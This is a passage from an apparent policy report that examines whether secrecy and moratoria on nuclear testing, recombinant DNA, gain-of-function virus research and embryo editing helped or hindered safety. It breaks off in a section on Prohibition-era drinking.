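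Hanford normally let used fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it, so that most of the radioactive iodine decayed. Filters then caught about 90% of what was left. On 3 December 1949 the staff dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and left the filters off. The iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the fuel contained about 600 times as much radioactive iodine as it would have after 90 days. About 8,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine went up the chimney.

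The weather was unsuitable for the test, but Jack Healy, a Hanford safety scientist, decided to go ahead. The plume hung over the area for days. According to the *ACHRE Report*, readings on plants reached 400 times the limit then set to protect livestock from long-term exposure. Hanford's manager thought the risk to staff negligible but wrote that the safety divisions would resist a repeat. Nobody yet knew that people, and especially children, take in most of the radioactive iodine by drinking milk from cows that graze on contaminated grass. The effects on public health were quite limited, but the planners had not known enough to be sure they would be.

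The Green Run release became public in 1986, after activists persuaded the Department of Energy to publish 19,000 pages about Hanford. Investigators later found several hundred more secret releases at American sites. The Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence don't mention the Green Run, so it may not have been useful.

Hanford's routine operations had released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1947, over eighty times as much as the Green Run. The AEC reviewed safety when it took over in 1947, and by 1949 daily emissions were a thousandth of their wartime peak. All of this happened in secret, and as at Fort Detrick, people inside a closed programme could make it much safer when they had the authority and the money.

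Hanford's neighbours, however, could do nothing to protect themselves. During the war General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, refused to allow a practice evacuation because it would break security. In 1946 a Hanford biologist posed as an agriculture official to measure the thyroids of farm animals without telling the farmers why. In 1954 managers considered closing parts of the Columbia River to fishing. They published no warning or figures for many years, partly to avoid publicity and partly because an enemy might work out how much plutonium the plant made.

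Secrecy also weakened outside review of the army's radiological weapons, which were meant to scatter radioactive material. The army conducted 65 field tests at Dugway in Utah between 1949 and 1952, and set up a panel of experts to check the danger to the public. The panel's chairman, Joseph Hamilton, was a strong advocate of the weapons. The panel still raised real concerns about radioactive dust. Hamilton also worried that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters would discover the contamination and cause a scandal. He proposed announcing the tests, but defence officials refused. The AEC's medical advisers had argued in 1948 that scientists would do better work if the general subject were public.

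### The explosion at Kyshtym

On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, the Soviet counterpart of Hanford, in the Ural mountains. The tank's cooling had failed, and the waste heated up and dried out until it blew off the concrete lid. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell close to the tank, but roughly a tenth drifted over about 300 kilometres of countryside.

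Soviet authorities moved about a thousand people out of the nearest villages within days and roughly ten thousand over the next two years, without telling them the real reason. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the closed city where it happened did not appear on maps. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned the disaster in a British magazine, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev then reconstructed much of the accident from Soviet papers on radioactivity in lakes and wildlife that omitted the source of the contamination. The CIA had received reports of the accident years earlier and kept them secret. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989.

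For about thirty years, secrecy kept engineers who ran similar tanks elsewhere from studying the accident. In 1990, American officials were still trying to establish whether some of Hanford's waste tanks might explode. Secrecy didn't cause the cooling to fail, though, and an open plant can also neglect a tank.

### What the Chernobyl operators didn't know

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was legal and produced electricity. That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking rules. Foreign experts found this plausible and repeated it. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, moved much of the blame to the reactor's design and to the people who had known about its faults.

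The worst fault was in the emergency shutdown, which stops a reactor by pushing control rods into its core. In this design, if the rods had been almost fully withdrawn, pushing them in could briefly raise the power in the lower part of the core. Physicists measured the effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. Unit 4 exploded two and a half years later, probably after its operators pressed the shutdown button.

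INSAG-7 reprints a Soviet commission's account of earlier warnings. In November 1975 a reactor of the same type near Leningrad had an accident that released radioactivity. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, but a commission set up afterwards saw that the design was to blame. In 1976 experts called for a faster shutdown system. Nobody built one, and the people running the other plants never learned the real cause. After the 1983 measurements the chief designer wrote to the other plants, promising limits on how far operators could withdraw the rods, but he never imposed them and the matter was apparently forgotten. The government announced its main technical fixes less than six weeks after the explosion, so the designers had understood for some time what to do.

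Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's documents never mentioned that the shutdown system could raise the reactor's power instead of cutting it. Dyatlov went to prison for the accident and had a motive to blame the designers, but the IAEA's advisers agreed with him about the fault. They still criticized the operators for changing the test plan on the spot when the reactor was far from the planned conditions.

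Secrecy is only part of the explanation. The 1983 warning reached the other plants, but nobody acted on it. INSAG-7 puts more weight on a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production, and says that independent reviewers would surely have found the faults. Open industries can also fail to pass on a warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the cooling water. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but it had not done so by March 1979, when the same thing happened at Three Mile Island and melted about half of the reactor's core.

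After Three Mile Island, a public inquiry published an account of the missed warning, and within a year American power companies had founded an institute to share reports of faults. After the Leningrad accident, the Soviet authorities published a false cause, so other plants could not learn from it. Outside scrutiny might not have prevented either accident, but it made the American one much harder to ignore.

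### Testing during a moratorium

The first long halt to nuclear testing began in the autumn of 1958. President Eisenhower had reluctantly offered to stop for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union would start talks on inspection. Earlier that year, a government working group had been unable to agree on whether a halt would help or hurt the United States militarily, according to papers the State Department has published. Time's *The Atom* described the period as frustrating for the weapons specialists, and Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, note the pressure on Eisenhower and then on President Kennedy to end the halt. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

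A nuclear weapon contains ordinary explosive, which a fire or a plane crash can set off. Engineers call a weapon "one-point safe" if setting off that explosive at any single point will not cause a nuclear explosion. When the halt in testing began in 1958, they weren't sure that every American weapon met this standard, so Eisenhower secretly allowed the Los Alamos laboratory to go on with very small experiments to find out. *Hydronuclear experiments*, a later Los Alamos report, says that these released at most an insignificant amount of nuclear energy and exposed safety problems in some weapons of the time. The laboratory could not make some of the necessary changes until full testing resumed at the end of 1961.

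This is the clearest case in the nuclear record of a restriction delaying a safety improvement. The delay was at most about three years, and shorter for faults that the experiments uncovered late. If the United States had stopped every experiment, as the public believed it had, the laboratory would have found the faults even later. Some of the repairs evidently worked. When American bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, the ordinary explosive in several bombs went off and scattered plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion.

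A moratorium could openly exempt small safety experiments, which would avoid both the delay and the deceit. But the same experiments can also help to develop weapons, and other countries can't easily tell which purpose they serve.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. The United States carried out most of its 1,054 tests under this rule, and the public received far less radioactive fallout. Restricting where dangerous work is done can therefore make the remaining work safer for the public.

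### The unsafe warheads of 1990

The American arsenal still contained weapons with suspected safety problems in 1990, after almost thirty years of nearly continuous testing, which suggests that test bans were not the main reason for unsafe weapons. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president of the Sandia weapons laboratory, wrote to the government that older weapons carried by aircraft might not be safe in a fire or crash, and should be refitted or withdrawn. Bombers on alert carried one of the weapons that worried Sandia, a short-range missile, until June 1990. In May 1990 the Washington Post reported that the army's nuclear artillery shells might also explode in an accident.

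Congress asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to investigate. They had security clearances but did not work for the weapons programme, and they published their main findings in December 1990. New computer simulations had shown that some warheads were more likely to cause an accidental nuclear explosion than their designers had believed. Only about a quarter of the stockpile used a modern explosive that is very hard to set off by accident, although it had been available for more than ten years. The panel was especially concerned about the navy's newest warhead, for the Trident submarine missile. The navy had chosen the older explosive because the safer one would have added weight and reduced the missile's range.

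| Safety problem | Could the US test? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons not proved one-point safe, 1958–1961 | Only in very small experiments | Some fixes waited until testing resumed |
| Older weapons on aircraft, reported in 1974 | Yes | One missile stayed on alert bombers until 1990 |
| Army artillery shells, publicly reported in 1990 | Yes | The army withdrew them after 1991 |
| Trident warhead with the older explosive | Yes, until 1992 | Still in service |

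In three of the four cases, the government could have tested a safer replacement but put it off, usually because the military wanted to spend the money on something else or didn't want to give up missile range. The Energy Department lists safety as the main purpose of fewer than one in ten of its tests. Designers also learned something about safety from other tests, but being allowed to test didn't by itself lead anyone to test for safety.

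### The tests that Congress allowed and Clinton refused

In September 1992 Congress passed a law that stopped nuclear testing for nine months. The law then allowed up to fifteen tests before October 1996, mainly to add modern safety features to existing warheads, and none afterwards unless another country tested. The United States carried out its last test on 23 September 1992. In July 1993 President Clinton decided not to use the fifteen tests. He accepted that they might bring some improvement in safety and reliability, but thought that they would encourage other countries to resume testing and that this mattered more. China tested that October, but the United States still did not resume testing.

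Critics say that Clinton gave up safety for diplomacy. The Trident warhead never received the safer explosive, and engineers who refurbished it in the following decades used the same kind of explosive again. Designers are reluctant to put a substantially different warhead into service without a test explosion. From 2004 the weapons laboratories proposed a new warhead with better safety features and said they could certify it without testing, but Congress stopped funding it in 2007. The 1958 moratorium had given designers some reason for caution. In 1987 Livermore, the second American design laboratory, told Congress that about a third of the weapon types introduced since 1958 had later needed explosive tests to solve a problem. Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, replied that most of those weapons had not been tested properly in the first place, so they were weak evidence about a well-tested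 arsenal.

Clinton's defenders point out that the government could make the arsenal safer more quickly by retiring the least safe weapons. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew the artillery shells and the suspect missile. The air force later moved safer warheads from a retired missile onto its remaining missiles.

An invented example shows how much retiring old weapons can reduce the risk of accidents. Suppose an arsenal has 15,000 older weapons, each with a one-in-a-million chance a year of an accident that scatters plutonium, and 5,000 modern ones that are ten times safer. The expected number of accidents is 0.0155 a year. Running a series of tests and then refitting every old weapon would cut this to 0.002. Retiring 13,000 of the old ones without any tests would cut it to 0.0025. Refitting the other 2,000 as well, after tests, would cut it to 0.0007. On these numbers, refusing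 the tests still leaves a higher risk, but the difference is much smaller than the critics' argument suggests if it ignores retirement.

### Certifying weapons without explosions

Since the mid-1990s the United States has relied on a program called stockpile stewardship. Engineers take sample warheads apart each year to look for ageing, replace worn parts, and use supercomputers to predict how the weapons would behave. Laser experiments and underground experiments in Nevada provide data for the models. The Nevada experiments use plutonium but do not set off a self-sustaining chain reaction. The heads of the weapons laboratories report every year on whether the country needs a nuclear test to be sure of its weapons, and so far they have not said that it does.

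The stewardship programme pays for the laboratories those directors run, so their word alone would be weak evidence. But outsiders with access to classified material have agreed with them. A 1995 study led by Drell for JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the government, concluded that the country could keep confidence in its weapons without testing. A National Academies committee reached a similar conclusion in 2002 but said it depended on the government paying for the work. In 2012 another Academies committee found that the laboratories understood the weapons better than they had when testing was allowed. Simulation also has a good record on safety, since it exposed the problems of 1990, which decades of explosions had not revealed.

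The sceptics' best argument is that the laboratories are losing people with testing experience. The computer models depend on data from more than a thousand past tests, and on scientists who know when to distrust the models. Someone who was 25 at the last test in 1992 is now 59. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work on biological weapons gives reason to take this loss of tacit knowledge seriously, although the laboratories, unlike a covert programme, can train successors openly among cleared colleagues. Foster, who had sat on the 1990 panel with Drell, later chaired a commission that wanted the Nevada site ready to test within three months to a year. He and Drell had seen the same faults, and disagreed mainly about how far to trust future scientists to notice new ones.

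A nuclear test explosion would not settle that disagreement, because one successful test shows only that one warhead worked once. Nobody could carry out a million tests, so checking whether accidents are rarer than one in a million takes calculation and many smaller experiments.

### The argument since October 2025

At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced an order to the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, does the testing. Statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary left unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said that the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions.

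Experts interviewed for *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow, and that testing would help them catch up with American knowledge. Clinton cited this risk in 1993 as a reason not to test. A safety test by one country can increase total risk if its rivals use the opportunity to develop new weapons.

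Recent arguments for nuclear testing have had little to do with warhead accidents. *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, called in November 2026 for new tests to find out how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear attack. Others worry that rivals are already testing. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make it easier to detect small, muffled nuclear explosions of the kind China allegedly carries out in secret. NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, said it had used only chemical explosives in the experiment, held in Nevada on 30 September.

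If the allegation is true, countries that obey a test ban are missing some knowledge that a country breaking it obtains. That would not show whether the hidden tests endanger the public or serve safety, and secrecy prevents outsiders from finding out. Inspectors might help, and in October 2026 the American and Chinese governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). Such visits could reassure each side about what the other is building, but they would improve safety only if the visitors were also allowed to ask about accidents.

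## Research moratoria on genetic engineering, dangerous viruses and edited embryos

During the halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958, President Eisenhower secretly let weapon designers continue small safety experiments. Biologists have also paused dangerous work, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the government cut off funding. Their pauses were mostly public, so it is easier to see how much of the research ended, whether any of it moved elsewhere, and whether anyone used the time to find out how dangerous it was.

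### The 1974 halt on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different species, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. In June 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that the modified bacteria might give people cancer (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). Berg postponed the experiment.

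In July 1974 Berg and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to defer certain recombinant DNA experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them. The committee also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international conference. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the halt. A small breach could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign that the work moved abroad or underground.

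The halt was easier to accept because it covered only some experiments and was expected to be temporary. In February 1975, seven months after the letter, 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar in California and recommended going ahead with most of the work under safety rules. The NIH's new advisory committee first met the day after the conference, and the NIH issued its guidelines in mid-1976.

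The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists handle everything through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets. They also required biological containment, an idea from Asilomar, which meant using bacteria that survive poorly outside the laboratory. For the most disabled strains, researchers had to send the NIH data on survival. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, calls this a major advance. Scientists could often do a riskier experiment in a less elaborate laboratory if they chose a weaker strain, so they had a reason to make their bacteria safer.

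Precautions take time and money. At an earlier meeting in 1973, the Yale scientist Francis Black warned that they would reduce the number of grants and slow the fight against cancer, and said that "it behooves us to accept some risk". *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes the remark.

### Testing the danger under the rules

Supporters of the halt could only find out whether the technique was dangerous by using it. Philippe Kourilsky, who attended Asilomar, asked how anyone could learn the truth "without taking a minimum of risk". *Trust in Science*, an article on the ethics of bans in biology, explains that the conference dealt with this problem by separating research from use and keeping the research inside containment.

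The NIH planned a "worst case" experiment in which its scientists would put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes cancer in mice but no known human disease, into disabled bacteria and see whether mice exposed to them caught the virus. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for such work, and the United States had hardly any. Time's *Doomsday* reported in 1977 that two were almost ready, one in a sealed trailer in Bethesda and the other in the old germ-warfare buildings at Fort Detrick.

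On 31 May 1977 an infant living near Fort Detrick sued to stop the experiment. The government agreed to finish an environmental impact statement and then give thirty days' notice before starting the experiment. The statement became final on 28 November. Smith (1978), in *Mack v. Califano*, refused to block the work. The judge found that the material was unlikely to escape, that the bacteria would die if it did, and that an injunction would delay important scientific information.

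The polyoma experiment could therefore not begin before 28 December 1977, almost three and a half years after Berg's letter and about eighteen months after the guidelines. The containment rules delayed the test of whether they were necessary. But the lawsuit accounts for up to seven months of the delay, and without the halt perhaps nobody would have paid for the test.

The NIH began to relax the rules before it had the results. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserted DNA could not make it cause disease. In December 1978 the NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least risky. It proposed a formal plan for assessing the risks only in April 1979 and completed the plan that September. Talbot, who was an NIH official, writes that risk experiments provided some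 of the support for the changes over the years.

Most scientists were reassured when mice exposed to the bacteria did not catch polyoma, but a microbiologist on the advisory committee was not. Writing from Harvard Medical School (1979), he urged the NIH director to reconsider a broad exemption for *E. coli* research. He argued that the polyoma results suggested a risk, that supposedly disabled bacteria had survived in people better than predicted, and that nobody had tested whether they could pass genes to the main bacteria of the human gut. He also complained about how the committee had handled a proposal to send pieces of foot-and-mouth virus to a biotechnology company. None of the experts who came to support the proposal had mentioned that the disease had broken out the year before near the federal laboratory that studied it, and a lay member told the rest of the committee only after they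 had voted.

He admitted that most of his peers disagreed with him, and later experience supports their view. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. But his complaint about the order of events still has merit, because the NIH relaxed the rules while it was still learning from the tests meant to justify relaxing them.

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA applied only to institutions with federal money, so researchers could have avoided them by working at private firms. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. From 1980 the NIH let companies register their work voluntarily, and many did, some probably because they had decided that approval was good for business.

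Cities also regulated the research. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how officials and residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, came to treat the hazards of recombinant DNA as a matter of local public health rather than national research policy. In 1976 the city council asked Harvard and MIT to halt P3 and P4 work for six months while a review board studied the risks. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, and no member knew anything about the subject beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH rules with a few additions. The council adopted its report in February 1977.

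### The pause on dangerous virus research

In 2011 two laboratories, one in Wisconsin and one in the Netherlands, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for sixty days, but the halt lasted a year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the U.S. government issued new rules in February 2013, a month after the work resumed.

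After several accidents in federal laboratories in the summer of 2014, a group meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for an assessment of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed its statement, and hundreds signed a rival statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards. The government announced its funding pause in October. The NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Press reports at the end of the pause gave a total of 21 projects, ten of which the NIH had exempted.

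Those exemptions suggest the pause covered too much at first. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* describes influenza projects that officials put on hold and later judged low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had to stop all his laboratory work on seasonal flu. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who had advised the government, thought perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide did the riskiest kind of experiment, only a handful of them in the United States.

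During the pause, the NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits, and in 2016 the government's biosecurity advisers concluded that only a small part of the research needed extra oversight. Gryphon's report ran to more than a thousand pages, but its calculations relied on existing evidence, which was thin. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service still found that no single body collected reports of laboratory accidents, and that institutions kept some of them private. The three-year pause had not produced the basic data needed for a better risk estimate.

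The White House published guidance for a new review system in January 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted its version that December and ended the pause after three years and two months. No other agency set up such a system. A government committee, whose members are anonymous, then reviewed the proposals the NIH sent it. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the committee reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged.

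The review process could be very slow. One team applied in February 2022 for funding to study mutations in the COVID-19 virus using a weakened strain. The committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because the results might no longer be useful after so long a delay. The system was lenient in that it examined few projects, but scientists whose projects it did examine could wait years without learning what would make their work acceptable.

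Whether the pause prevented safety testing depends on the value of the halted experiments. Supporters say the experiments test natural viruses by showing which mutations health officials should watch for. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who campaigned for tighter control, doubts that mutations made in a laboratory reliably predict what will happen in nature. If he is right, the pause prevented little useful testing, at least from the riskiest projects.

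### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The NIH withdrew its instructions for a policy written under President Biden that was about to take effect. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that by 9 May no other agency had told laboratories what to do instead.

The NIH suspended forty projects under the order. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. In July 2026, the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) stated that the projects would stay paused until the agency had written its rules and the government had set up a new review board. The planned starting date was mid-November, eighteen months after the order.

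The new policy forbids federal money for any experiment that makes a microbe more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), earlier rules relied on a limited list of microbes. Lipsitch thinks the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how officials apply it. The American microbiology society fears that the policy will weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

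The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also covers some of the work that continues. A university with federal life-science funding must report each year any such research it does with other money. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. The scientist can lose federal funding for up to five years for failing to recognise and report such a result. But reporting it may end the project, so researchers still have some reason to describe an ambiguous result as harmless.

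These duties do not apply to firms and institutes with no federal funding. The government only encourages them to adopt similar checks, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new law. It has also barred its agencies from funding life-science research in "countries of concern". This keeps it from paying for dangerous experiments there, but it also ends the safety conditions that came with the money.

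### Did the research move?

There is little direct evidence that American restrictions pushed dangerous virus research abroad. The best survey of the field is by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which used machine learning and expert review to find about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022. Researchers with American affiliations contributed to about half of them. But the papers include experiments that weaken microbes as well as ones that strengthen them, and about 24% concern vaccine development. The American share is also a single figure for the whole period, so it can't show whether that share fell after October 2014.

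A proper test would count only the kinds of experiment that the pause covered, by year and country. Even that might not settle the matter, because there are so few of these experiments. If foreign laboratories published an average of six such papers a year, they would publish eight or more in about one year out of four by chance alone. A rise from six to eight after an American pause would therefore be weak evidence that the work had moved abroad.

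Much of the argument therefore rests on researchers' fears. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina, told Undark in *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* that he worries the work will shift to countries with looser rules. Some American scientists are leaving, and Associated Press' *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts* (2026) describes foreign universities recruiting them with offers of stable funding and academic freedom. But it attributes the departures to budget cuts and political interference in science generally, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the pathogen rules.

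No one seems to have measured a shift to private money either. Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that the private sector does a quarter of American research on human pathogens. The federal rules could miss that much work, but the estimate doesn't show whether they caused the private share to grow.

The best-known foreign project in this debate doesn't show displacement either. In 2014 the NIH began funding a study of bat coronaviruses that included experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics think the American pause should have covered those experiments, but the NIH decided that they did not meet the criteria. The money was American and the collaboration was open, so the dispute is about the scope of the pause. Nobody has established whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident or with infected animals. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee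 judged a research accident likely, while the Democratic minority considered both explanations plausible.

Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but American scientists have continued it with university and private funds. They have published a good deal of this research, including gene-editing experiments, so the funding ban did not make the work secret.

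### He Jiankui's edited embryos

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos whose DNA he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting genes at a chosen point. He wanted to disable a gene that most strains of HIV need to infect cells. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already wash a father's sperm to prevent him from passing on the virus, so the girls had no medical need for the edit.

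Chinese guidelines from 2003 let scientists study early embryos but forbade implanting them afterwards. In 2015, in open research under these limits, a team in Guangzhou edited human embryos that could not develop into babies. The team reported two serious problems: unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA, and embryos in which only some cells carried the edit. He Jiankui could read these results, so he did not lack safety knowledge.

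When He presented data at a conference in Hong Kong, outside scientists quickly found faults in the experiment. He had meant to imitate a natural mutation that protects against HIV, but neither girl had it. Their changes were new, and nobody had tested them in animals. One girl also seemed to have a normal copy of the gene, so she was probably not protected. He had checked only a few cells from each embryo, so he couldn't rule out different changes in the rest of the body. The tests had also found a possible unintended change in one embryo, and the parents chose to use it anyway. They had signed a consent form that described the experiment as work on an AIDS vaccine.

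Most of these faults were visible in He's slides, so an independent review before the pregnancy would probably have caught them. A court in Shenzhen found that He and two colleagues had forged ethical approval and sent other men for blood tests in place of volunteers with HIV. In December 2019, after a third edited child had been born, it sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

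The rules gave He Jiankui a reason to hide the work, since an honest application would almost certainly have failed. But he planned to reveal it eventually and had prepared publicity for the births. He had also told several American scientists about the plan in advance. Some urged him to stop, but none made it public, partly because it was not obvious which authority in China they should tell. An international body that could receive such warnings might have helped, even with the ban unchanged.

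The guidelines also carried no specific criminal penalty. He Jiankui pointed to a 2017 report by the American National Academies that accepted such trials in principle under strict conditions. A vague or lightly enforced rule may have led a reckless scientist to think he would be forgiven if he succeeded. A Chinese law that took effect in 2021 made implanting edited embryos a crime. That should deter more people, but anyone who still goes ahead will have a stronger reason to hide it permanently.

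Whether the ban did more harm than good depends on how many other people it stopped from editing embryos. Suppose that open review would have halved the risk to each edited child. He Jiankui's secret experiment produced three children, so the ban raised the expected harm only if fewer than six edited children would have been born without it. The technique was cheap and fertility clinics are common, so six seems a low estimate without the ban, though nobody can verify it. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov openly proposed to implant edited embryos, and Russia's health ministry called the proposal premature. No further births from edited embryos were publicly known when He left prison in 2022.

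### What made some halts more useful

| Halt | Length | Planned end | Work on the risks | Agreement among researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Seven months for most experiments | An international conference | Weakened bacteria, then experiments on infection and survival | Protests, but general compliance |
| H5N1 flu, 2012 | One year | Sixty days, later extended | Mainly discussion and new funding rules | The leading groups volunteered |
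| US virus funding, 2014 | Three years and two months | Whenever a new policy was ready | A study based on existing data | Sharply divided |
| US virus funding, 2025 | At least fourteen months for suspended projects | Whenever new rules and a review board were ready | Project-by-project review | Divided |
| Implanting edited embryos | Indefinite | None | Experiments on embryos that nobody implants | Broad, though He broke ranks |

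The recombinant DNA halt was short, had a definite next step, and produced the most safety testing. Its deadline may have been a result of favorable conditions rather than the cause of its success. Researchers could agree on an early end because they could weaken bacteria fairly easily and because many were worried about their own experiments. The virologists of 2014 disagreed about whether there was a problem at all, so a longer argument was almost inevitable.

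The H5N1 halt also had a deadline, but lasted ten months past it. The halt on implanting edited embryos has no end date, yet scientists have kept testing the technique because they can study what CRISPR does to an embryo without implanting it. A clear line between studying a technology and using it can therefore matter more for continued testing than an end date. Virus research has no such line, because a virus can infect the person studying it in the laboratory.

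Money for risk research helps most if a moratorium allows that research from the start. The NIH could have built P4 laboratories and approved the polyoma experiment as soon as scientists agreed to the moratorium in 1974. In 2014 it could have paid laboratories to record every spill and infection in a common format, without anyone making a dangerous new virus.

The rules can also reward people for making their work safer. Under the 1976 guidelines, scientists who used weaker bacteria could often work in a cheaper laboratory. But in 2017, safety officers at the University of Pittsburgh brought police to confiscate bird flu viruses from Seema Lakdawala, a flu researcher there, even though the viruses had arrived already weakened. The university later accepted that they were not dangerous. Lakdawala now avoids some experiments that she thinks matter for public health. The team that used a weakened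 COVID-19 virus also went through the full special review. Researchers have less reason to develop safer viruses if they get no credit for using them.

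## Bans on alcohol, cannabis vaping products and strong encryption

Accident rates for secret weapons programmes are rough guesses, but bans on things that ordinary people use leave better records because hospitals record the illnesses that follow. American records cover the national ban on alcohol that began in 1920 and an outbreak of lung injury among cannabis users in 2019. Computer scientists could measure the effects of a third restriction, on exports of strong encryption, by checking servers across the internet.

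### How much Americans drank during Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933 the US Constitution banned making, selling or transporting alcoholic drinks. Drinking stayed legal, and doctors and churches could still get alcohol. Bootleggers published no sales figures, so Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), inferred consumption from deaths from alcoholism and cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. They worked out how these measures had varied with alcohol sales when sales were legal, then used that relationship to estimate drinking during the ban.

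"Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition" (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates that consumption in the United States fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level. Within several years it had risen to 60% or 70% of that level, and it was about the same just after repeal.

The method can't fully separate how much people drank from how dangerous the drink was. If bootleg spirits killed more people per glass, the estimates of drinking would be too high. Sales after repeal also suggest that drinking fell a lot. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) reports that recorded consumption per person in 1934 was 37% of its 1910 peak. However, the Depression had left people with less to spend, and the official figure didn't include whatever bootleggers were still selling.

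Miron later changed his mind, concluding in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999) that the ban had a "modest and possibly even a positive effect" on drinking. He suggested that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that bootleggers may have saved so much by avoiding taxes and regulations that prices rose little. The main difficulty with this conclusion is that cirrhosis deaths fell. Among men, the rate dropped from 29.5 per 100,000 in 1911 to 10.7 in 1929, but much of the fall came before national Prohibition began in 1920. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2003) found that state bans had made very little difference to cirrhosis, and estimated that national Prohibition reduced it by only 10% to 20%.

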